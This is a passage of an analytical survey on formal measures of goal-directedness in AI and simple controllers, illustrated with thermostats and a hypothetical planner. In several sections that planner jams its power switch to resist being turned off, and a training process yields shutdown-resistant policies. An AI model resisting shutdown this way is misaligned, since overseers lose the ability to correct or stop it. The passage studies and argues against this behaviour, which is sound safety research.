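Describing a system as an agent is also shorter partly because of what the length counts. Someone who predicts a move from "it wants to win at Go" still has to work out which moves win, and the length of the description excludes that work. If a device's rules can be any computer program, one such program is a planner with a goal attached. A system's shortest description as a device is then never longer than its description as an agent by more than the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising the device's rules for computing time. Nearly everything may then look like an agent, because the agents' planning time is not penalised, so they suggest compensating with a heavier penalty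 on complicated goals. The system's behaviour does not determine how large these penalties should be. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. Unlike earlier measures, MEG does not compare the goal-based predictions with those of mechanical rules.

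The measure has to allow for agents that pursue a goal badly. For each level of success that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that is as random as possible while achieving it. Where a system makes a single choice, this policy picks action d in situation s with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / (sum of the same expression over all available actions)

Here U(d, s) is the expected utility of the action, and β expresses how competent the agent is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score of a system that chooses among N actions is then

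MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/N)]

with the average taken over the choices the system actually makes. If it makes several choices in a row, their contributions add up, and the utilities take later choices into account.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The model fits this behavior best when β is ln 2, which makes it also go toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the model's probabilities is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

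An on-off thermostat also chooses between two actions, so it can score at most ln 2, or 0.69, for each decision. It gets this score if it always makes the choice that is best for the temperature. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time and every mistake matters equally. The best model is then right 95% of the time, and the score is

0.693 + 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.49

If some mistakes matter more than others, the score depends on where they occur. Suppose half the readings are close to the set point, and a mistake at any of the others counts ten times as much. A thermostat that makes all its mistakes close to the set point scores 0.53, while one that makes the same number far from it scores 0.24. This makes sense, because something that cared about the temperature would be more careful when the room was freezing.

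The measure has several other properties that suit a thermostat:

- Multiplying the utility function by a constant changes nothing, so it makes no difference whether we measure the error in Celsius or Fahrenheit.
- If someone disconnects the heater, the controller scores zero for the room's temperature, even though it still sends the same signals, because it can no longer affect the temperature.
- If the heater affects people's comfort only through the room's temperature, the thermostat scores at least as high for the temperature as for comfort.

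The last property follows from a theorem about intermediate outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues value it because an agent that pursues something next week will already show signs of pursuing something tomorrow. The theorem also bears on Taylor's question about whether a torpedo aims to sink a ship or to equalise its microphone signals. If all the influence on a distant outcome passes through a nearer one, the nearer outcome scores at least as high, so the score tends to be higher for equalising the signals. The system's own actions are the nearest outcome of all, and every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for them, given enough freedom in choosing the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals for variables that exclude the actions, and warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little.

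They tested the measure in a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns, where an agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. Measured against the task's reward, an agent that always acted optimally scored 37.8. An agent that acted at random a tenth of the time scored only 2.4, presumably because an agent that cared about the cliff would not make random mistakes next to it. The same agent scored 26.1 when measured against a utility function that a neural network had fitted to its behaviour. Enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four made the task easier and lowered the optimal agent's score to between 17 and 21. An easy goal gives less evidence of goal-directedness because more policies reach it by accident. Similarly, keeping a room between 5 °C and 35 °C is weak evidence that a heater is goal-directed.

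These scores can't serve as a general scale of agency, however, because they also depend on how many decisions are recorded and how many options each one offers. A thermostat that makes 55 uniquely correct choices in a row scores 38.1, slightly more than the optimal agent in the grid. A controller with a hundred heating levels could score up to 4.6 per decision, compared with at most 0.69 for an on-off switch. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as an amount of evidence, and a longer record contains more evidence.

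A thermostat with its wires reversed, which heats warm rooms and never cold ones, gets the full 0.69 for comfort because the measure treats reliably making things worse as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could correct this. A second problem is harder to fix. The score depends on the situations that actually arose, so when the weather is cold enough that heating is always the right choice, a heater stuck on also scores 0.69, even though it ignores the thermometer.

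MEG and the agent-device probability give different results for an ordinary thermostat because they compare a goal-based description with different alternatives. The agent-device probability, from Orseau and colleagues, compares it with mechanical rules, which puts the thermostat on the borderline. MEG compares it only with a coin toss, so the thermostat gets the highest score it can. MEG is therefore a reasonable measure of whether behaviour favours an outcome, but a poor guide to whether we need the goal to explain that behaviour.

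### A goal for every rule

Both measures need an observer to restrict the possible goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask what happens without any restriction. They study "as if" agency, the extent to which a system behaves as though it were an agent, and leave open whether a real agent needs something more. They argue that even if sceptics are right that a thermostat lacks some important property, a theory of the sense in which it behaves like an agent is still worth having.

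In McGregor and colleagues' framework, the observer knows how the system would respond to any series of inputs, and imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, sends back sensor readings, and on some steps also gives a hidden signal of success. They call this a teleo-environment. It combines a goal with beliefs about the world, which don't have to be true. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment to the system if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding in it at least once.

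Success "at least once" suits a torpedo better than a thermostat, as did the "final condition" of 1943. But the framework can still cover a thermostat if we define success as an imagined inspector, who visits once at a random time, finding the room close to 20 °C. The best policy is then to keep the room close to that temperature for as much of the time as possible. We could equally attribute to the thermostat the belief that it is controlling the depth of water in a tank, since its policy would be just as good for that task.

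McGregor and colleagues report two results about which systems can have a goal-based description, and *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full mathematics. The first result is that every system can have one, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is impossible whatever the system does, then every policy is equally good, including a doorstop's policy of doing nothing.

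The second result is that a system's policy is the only best one for some environment exactly when the policy contains no randomness. A random policy is a mixture of non-random ones, at least one of which must do equally well. If a policy isn't random, we can imagine an environment in which any departure from it destroys all chance of success. For the thermostat, we could suppose it believes that failing to heat at 17 °C, or heating at 23 °C, would make success permanently impossible. A thermostat with its wires reversed can be described equally well in this way, with the opposite beliefs.

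McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour, and they name the work of Orseau and colleagues as an example of this approach. That work can still be useful, because an observer who considers some goals more plausible than others can learn from behaviour. In the thermostat with two readings, the problem arose only when the observer had a goal for every rule. But the theorem shows that the observer has to supply the judgements of plausibility, because optimality alone does not exclude anything. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which of the permitted descriptions is better, and they suspect that the answer involves limits on a system's memory and reasoning.

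They also found that the beliefs we attribute to a system can change in ways that don't match the evidence. Suppose a heating controller has to thaw a frozen pipe at least once during the night, and has no sensor on the pipe. Its first burst of heat works 90% of the time, so after that burst an outside observer would conclude that the pipe has probably thawed. But if it has, nothing the controller does now can matter, so the best policy is to carry on as though the pipe were still frozen. We can therefore attribute to the controller the belief that it has not yet succeeded, though this is probably false. In this framework, the beliefs are whatever makes sense of the actions given the goal.

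### Comparing a policy with random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that researchers could apply to large neural networks. Their idea is to compare two ways of generating a policy at random. One is to choose every action by lot. The other is to assign random rewards to the states of the environment, or to the steps between them, and then take a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio

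G = (chance of getting the policy by the second method) / (chance of getting it by the first)

A third method concentrates rewards in a few states or steps. It should favour policies that look further ahead, because an agent may have to take many unrewarded steps to reach a reward.

We can calculate the ratio for a simple thermostat. Suppose a room can be cold, comfortable or warm, and the controller can hold the temperature or move it one step. The controller has two options at each end and three in the middle, so there are 12 policies. If we assign rewards to the three temperatures at random, each is equally likely to have the highest. A far-sighted controller heads for that temperature and stays there. The thermostat's policy is to head for "comfortable" and stay, so its probability is 1/3 if we choose rewards at random and 1/12 if we choose policies at random, and G is 4.

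A controller that always cools the room as far as it can also gets 4, because heading for "cold" is just as likely to be optimal. A marble in a bowl gets 4 too, if we treat the slope as its controller, because it moves toward the middle from either side and stays there. A controller that keeps the room at whatever temperature it already has gets zero. The ratio therefore separates systems that settle on one state from those that don't, but it has the same difficulty with marbles as the 1950s definitions.

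Xu and Rivera give what they call a loose argument that short-sighted policies will tend to have low scores. That would be useful, since a planner that looked only an hour ahead gained nothing by jamming its power switch. But a short-sighted thermostat can have the same policy as a far-sighted one. In a room with three temperatures, correcting each error as it comes is also the best way to keep the room comfortable for years, so G gives both thermostats the same score.

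For anything larger, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier on examples of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from the second method, then G = p/(1 − p). They first tried this on 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed where it was. Policies looked more goal-directed if they stayed put in fewer states and could reach more states from those they visited. Some theorists associate the same features with seeking power. A thermostat stays put at only one temperature, so it looks fairly goal-directed by the first of these features, but this is because it returns to its set point and not because it keeps many states within reach.

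The later experiments are less convincing. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi, then altered some policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They expected lower scores, but the scores hardly changed. They also trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving some copies feedback on every word fragment and others feedback on only one or ten. A classifier could identify the kind of training from a model's internal activity, even on a different set of problems. The kind of feedback therefore leaves traces in the network, but the experiment does not establish whether those traces amount to having a goal. Xu and Rivera describe the results as preliminary.

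### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system can fail at a task because it is unable to do it or because it doesn't try very hard, and a measure based on performance mixes up the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness toward a given task as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance possible with the system's abilities − random performance)

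A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, however limited, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The heated room shows how this differs from success. In the cold spell, with −5 °C outside, performance is how close to 20 °C the room settles. A heater that can supply up to 3 degrees per hour could keep the room at exactly 20 °C. With a gain of 0.9 it leaves the room 2.5 degrees short, while random heating, which averages half power, would leave it 10 degrees short. The score is therefore 7.5/10, or 0.75, and integral action would raise it to 1. With the weaker heater, which can supply only 2 degrees per hour, the room settles at 15 °C. That heater is already at full power and nothing better is possible, so it scores 1 and counts as more goal-directed, even though its room is colder.

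But the score depends on what we count as an ability. If we say the stronger heater's controller can only follow its proportional rule, then it too is doing its best and scores 1. The score also depends on the choice of task. On the mild day, half power is exactly what the room needs, so random heating does about as well as possible and the formula gives no useful answer.

Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' abilities by testing them on parts of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to find the height of a block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured that well during the full task, and compared this with the towers it built. In other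 tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and build them while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, and all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level expected from full use of its abilities.

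The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models as well as the tasks. However, all the tasks used the same kind of blocks, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The method also assumes that a short task needs less motivation than a long one, and it covers only the goal in the instructions. Training may have taught a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing another goal effectively.

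A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also warns that failures of ability can look like the absence of a goal. It combines behavioural tests with probes for information about the goal in a model's internal activity. The agent it tested coped well with changes to the environment that didn't alter the difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

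### Adding the power switch to the test

Everitt and colleagues say that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for an AI to use unethical or unsafe means toward a longer-term goal. It is not enough by itself, since the weak heater scores 1 but can only produce heat. The block tasks did not test whether the models would use such means, because they gave the models no opportunity to prevent a shutdown or take something that belonged to someone else.

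The planner that jams its power switch behaves exactly like the ordinary loop as long as nobody reaches for the switch, so any measure that uses only their behaviour during that time must give them the same score.

Orseau and colleagues' method can separate them if the test includes the switch. Suppose the thermostat with two readings also faces a third situation, in which someone is about to turn off the power and the thermostat can either jam the switch or leave it alone. There are now eight possible rules. The observer still considers comfort and saving electricity as goals, and assumes that a system pursuing comfort would jam the switch. If the system jams it, the probability of "agent" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 0.80. If the system leaves the switch alone, as the loop does, neither goal fits its behavior and the probability is zero.

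But the observer could add a third goal, keeping the room comfortable for as long as the power is on. This fits the loop perfectly and brings its probability back up to 0.73. The loop then counts as an agent about as clearly as the planner did, but this goal gives it no reason to resist being switched off. We therefore can't predict from a high goal-directedness score alone whether a system will resist being switched off, because we also need to know which goal fits its behaviour.

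## 2022 to 2026: tests by intervention, and whether agency is an objective property

A goal-directedness score summarises how a system behaves in the recorded conditions. An experimenter can learn more by changing the effects of the system's actions and seeing whether it then behaves differently.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a definition by counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a measure based only on what a system actually does, like Orseau and colleagues'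 comparison of rules with goals, could mistake the rock for an agent.

### Changing what an action does

Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but because of ice it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%.

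Kenton and colleagues draw this as a diagram of three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Arrows show direct causal influence. Each variable also has a "mechanism" variable, which describes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or the ice now usually carries the mouse the wrong way, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that switches to going left passes the test.

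The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means of getting cheese. The method can also separate aims from side effects. A recommendation system might push its users toward extreme opinions because such users are easier to predict. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this influence is goal-directed if the system's policy would change when users' opinions responded differently to its recommendations.

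They prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals and which belong to the same agent, but only under strong assumptions. One is that agents always find the best policy after a change, which is not true of real mice. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as a single agent.

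### A heater that cools

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered so that it cools the room. In the heated room, the controller still calculates 0.9(20 − T), but this is now a rate of cooling. Below 20 °C the temperature obeys

dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) − 0.9(20 − T)

When it is 5 °C outside, a room at 18.5 °C loses 1.35 degrees per hour through the walls and another 1.35 to the cooler. As the room gets colder, the error grows, so the cooler works harder. The feedback has become positive, although the controller has not changed. If the cooler can remove at most 2 degrees per hour, the room drops below freezing after about eight hours and eventually settles at −15 °C. Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat as an agent because it does not adapt.

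A slightly more complicated controller could pass the test. Suppose that every morning it leaves the device off for half an hour, runs it for half an hour, and compares how fast the temperature changes in each period. If the room cools faster with the device running, the controller reverses its rule and cools at a rate of 0.9(T − 20) whenever the room is above 20 °C. The table shows the final temperature of a room that starts at 20 °C.

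| Controller connected to the cooler | 5 °C outside | 30 °C outside |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | −15 °C | 30 °C |
| Rule reversed after the morning test | 5 °C | 21 °C |

In hot weather the fixed controller never turns the cooler on, because the room is already above 20 °C. In cold weather the testing controller can't warm the room, so it leaves the cooler off, which is the best it can do. To pass the test, a controller therefore needs a policy that suits the new circumstances, even if it can no longer reach the set point. Ashby's homeostat would also have passed in many cases, since it changed its own connections until its needles were back within limits.

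People have the same problem when they first steer a boat with a tiller, which they have to push left to go right. Most learn within a few minutes. In Powers's experiment, the altered handle worked backwards only near the middle of the screen, and a simple simulated loop performed about as well as people did. If the handle had worked backwards everywhere, the people would probably have adapted and the loop would have driven its bar off the screen.

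A system can adapt only if it can find out about the change, and Kenton and colleagues build this into their test. It makes a difference for the planner that jammed its power switch. That planner expected the room to be warmer if it stayed on. If somebody tells it about the cooler, it predicts −15 °C if it stays on and 5 °C if the householder switches it off. Using squared error as before, with a 50% chance of a switch-off and a cost of 10 for jamming, the options are now

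leave the switch alone: 0.5 × 1,225 + 0.5 × 225 = 725

jam the switch: 1,225 + 10 = 1,235

so the planner leaves the switch alone. If nobody tells it about the cooler, it will jam the switch and freeze the house. Telling the thermostat about the cooler would make no difference, because it has nowhere to store the information.

### The engineer who refits the device

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. Once engineers have frozen the policy, it generally doesn't count as an agent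 on its own, though a frozen policy that had learned to test its equipment, like the controller above, presumably would.

For the thermostat, this puts the agency mostly in the engineer, much as Jonas thought a torpedo's purpose belonged to whoever launched it. But a corkscrew together with its designer also passes the test, since she would have made a different shape if corks were different. We therefore learn little about a device from a joint pass, which doesn't distinguish a thermostat, which corrects for the weather without the engineer's help, from a corkscrew, which doesn't correct for anything.

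Including the creation process is still useful for safety. An engineer could fit a thermostat with a lock that closes over its power switch whenever a hand approaches. The device would resist being switched off without adapting to anything, because the engineer built it to. A training process could also produce a policy that resists shutdown, because policies that kept running earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Passing the adaptation test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a device to be dangerous. The controller that tests its equipment passes, but it doesn't respond to a hand on the switch.

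### Choices behind the verdict

Whether the thermostat counted as an agent depended on whether its engineer was included in the analysis. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every judgment about agency depends on such choices. They start from a common definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

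The source of an action depends on which causes we include in the model. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person exploring with a stick, who may treat it as part of herself or as part of the world. Similarly, under the energy test of 1943, Watt's governor is active only if we count the engine as part of it. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method also depends on what the model includes. If a diagram of a house includes temperature but leaves out comfort, the procedure will label temperature as the goal, even if the designer cared about comfort.

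Abel and colleagues use the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C. We could call this its goal, just as we could say that a rock's goal is to convince everybody that it is a rock, so we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful goals. Adaptation raises a similar problem. The controller that tests its equipment reverses its heating rule, but we could also describe it as following one fixed rule, "test the device, then use it in whichever direction helps". We could also say that even the plain thermostat adapts, because it changes its output when the temperature changes.

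One observer might therefore say that the thermostat adapts all day, another that it never adapts, and a third that it adapts whenever the engineer visits. They disagree about what to call adaptation, but all three predict the same temperatures, including a fall to −15 °C in the room with the cooler unless somebody intervenes.

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a passenger's speed may be zero relative to the train and 100 km/h relative to the ground. Both figures are objective, and a simple formula converts one into the other. Abel and colleagues do not yet have anything like this for agency, and they acknowledge that they have neither defined a frame mathematically nor proved their claim. They also call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, because someone who wants to know whether the heating will still work after a change of equipment has a good reason to count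 only changes in the rule. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, an idea they take from Dennett.

### Whether there is anything to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure like MacDermott and colleagues' shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

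One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just food, and it may want it now or later. For any goal we name, there is another with one more condition. A thermostat might be keeping the room at 20 °C, or keeping it at 20 °C while the power is on, and its ordinary behaviour fits both.

They also consider cases in which a system's choices make no difference. A stone in the mouse's place cannot move, so its best behaviour is the same as random behaviour. They concede that MacDermott and colleagues' measure may already deal with this case, since it gives a score of zero for any outcome that a system can't affect. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse affects the outcome now depends on how we describe the outcome, such as whether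 falling in from the left counts as different from falling in from the right. Other cases are hard to compute. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't solve the problem either. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

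This experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks required different behaviour, the weights must have contained the difference, even though the classifier could not find it. If the same network could do both tasks, there may have been no difference to find. And anyone can read a thermostat's set point on its dial. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that what happens inside a system may not settle what its goal is about. They give the example of a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Dennett's thermostat had a similar problem, since the same controller could regulate the depth of water in a tank.

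The best reply to both papers is that we can choose how to describe a system, but not how well that description works. Dung takes roughly this view in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Like Dennett, he attributes goals to a system where this helps us predict, understand or control it, but he holds that the simplest kind of goal-directedness consists in "objective patterns of behavior".

Suppose one observer says the thermostat is trying to keep the room near 20 °C, and another says it is trying to save electricity. On the mild day, a window opens and the heat leak doubles. The first observer expects the heating to increase, and the second expects no increase. The heating rises from 1.35 to about 2.45 degrees per hour, so the first observer is right, regardless of what either prefers.

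This also makes the problem of specific goals less serious. To find out whether a controller's goal is "20 °C" or "20 °C while the power is on", we can switch off the power. If two descriptions imply the same behaviour in every possible situation, we don't need to choose between them.

However, the reply doesn't show that the thermostat has a single true goal. "It wants the room to be at 20 °C" predicts its behaviour well if we test it with cold weather, but badly if we test it with a cooler or a hand on the switch. How well a description predicts behaviour over a given range of situations is objective, but people may reasonably care about different ranges. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept most of this, since they say they are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only in suitable settings.

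### Recent definitions applied to the thermostat

Dung describes agency as a profile with five dimensions. Here is how they seem to apply to a thermostat.

| Dimension | What it takes | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states and maintaining them despite disturbances | Yes, at the lowest level |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt and, at higher levels, learning | Starts by itself but learns nothing |
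| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help from others | Yes |
| Planning | Having learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching others | None |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons that it can reflect on | None |

Dung denies that a pocket calculator has goals, because it has no state that it keeps returning to. The thermostat does have such a state, and Dung counts anything minimally goal-directed as an agent to some degree. The thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy than a language model without tools, which waits for a prompt and produces only text. These higher scores in the profile do not imply that the thermostat is the more capable system.

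Above the minimum, Dung distinguishes habit from goal-directed control, in which a system separately represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it. Psychologists test animals for such control by making a reward less attractive and seeing whether the animal stops working for it. The thermostat does well on a crude version of this test. If we turn the dial down from 20 °C to 15 °C, it immediately stops heating a room at 18 °C. But it doesn't represent what the heater does, so it keeps running the cooler in a freezing room.

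The American psychologist Michael Tomasello bases his account of agency on feedback control. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he argues that evolution could not prepare organisms for every situation, so some work as feedback control systems that pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to reach them, and monitor whether their behaviour is effective. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) adds that the animals on the evolutionary line to humans had successively more complex architectures of this kind. emptywheel's *Free Will, Agency, And Evolution*, a blog post about an earlier book by Tomasello, uses a thermostat to explain the basic idea.

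The thermostat does not fully meet Tomasello's definition, though, because it does not choose between ways of warming the room, and it monitors the temperature but not whether the heater is helping. A system that monitored the effectiveness of its behaviour would detect that the cooler was making things worse, so this part of Tomasello's account is close to Kenton and colleagues' test. OpenEvo's *Tomasello’s Feedback Control Model for understanding the evolution of agency* also places "animate (non-agentive) actors" below goal-directed agents, so being alive and active is not enough to qualify as one.

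*Agency* (2024) treats a set point as a goal but holds that agency requires selecting the goal. It describes action as a hierarchy of control loops, from reflexes to voluntary behaviour, in which higher levels set the goals of lower ones. On this view, a thermostat has a goal, but the householder who chooses its set point is the agent.

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets the strictest requirements for agency of the recent accounts. Writing mainly about personal AI assistants, Ferreira requires perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a way of weighing what matters in the current situation. A system that completely lacks any one of these is not an agent. A thermostat with one set point has a sensor and feedback, and we might count the set point as an intent, but the definition excludes it because it never weighs anything and never has to choose between targets.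 Ferreira criticizes cybernetics on the grounds that feedback explains how a system pursues a target once the target is active, but not which of several targets should become active, or whether the system should act, ask or wait. For example, an assistant that receives a warning from work, a health alert and a message about an injured child has to decide which comes first.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes to separate systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. The thermostat stores its set point, unlike a marble in a bowl, which stops where it does only because of the bowl's shape. Whether the thermostat also stabilises its set point depends on what "stabilise" means, because the dial stays where it is left, but nothing turns it back if someone changes it. The thermostat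 keeps the temperature steady against disturbances, whereas the planner also has a reason to protect its set point.

### Disagreements about words and about behaviour

The heated room's three controllers respond differently when somebody interferes with them.

| What somebody does | Thermostat | Controller that tests its equipment | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a window | Heats more | Heats more | Heats more |
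| Turns the dial down to 15 °C | Works toward 15 °C | Works toward 15 °C | Has a reason to stop her |
| Replaces the heater with a cooler | Cools a cold room | Leaves the cooler off in a cold room | Stops guarding its switch, if it knows |
| Reaches for the power switch | Does nothing | Does nothing | Jams the switch |

Dung and Ferreira could agree on every entry in this table. On Dung's account, the thermostat would be a very limited kind of agent because of how it responds to the open window, but on Ferreira's it would not be an agent because it lacks other features. They disagree about how to use the word "agent", and no experiment on a thermostat will settle that. Whether to follow *Agency* in saying that the thermostat has a goal but no agency is also a question about how to use words, which no such experiment will settle.

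Kenton and colleagues require an agent to adapt, while Tomasello requires it to monitor its own effectiveness. These requirements are different because the systems that meet them behave differently in the third row. The difference matters in practice to someone replacing a heater with a cooler, who needs to know which kind of controller is connected to it.

Biologists have a related dispute about whether the word "agent" is useful in research. *Mind Everywhere* calls any system that can promote its goals an agent, including a single cell, and requires only persistence and plasticity for the lowest forms of intelligence. *Biological agency* replies that there is no evidence that this perspective can advance experiments, and that feedback mechanisms produced by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. The dispute is partly about words, but evidence could show whether thinking of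 cells as agents leads researchers to discoveries they would otherwise have missed.

Whether we call a system an agent matters more when nobody has yet filled in the table for it. Engineers know how a thermostat will respond to being switched off, so calling it an agent misleads nobody who understands it. With a large trained network, people may know only the result in the first row, that it reliably completes its tasks when something gets in the way. If they call it an agent for that reason and then expect it to resist being switched off, they are predicting the result in the last row without support from the first. It would be just as much of a mistake to decide that the network is not an agent because its weights are frozen, and to conclude that it won't resist.
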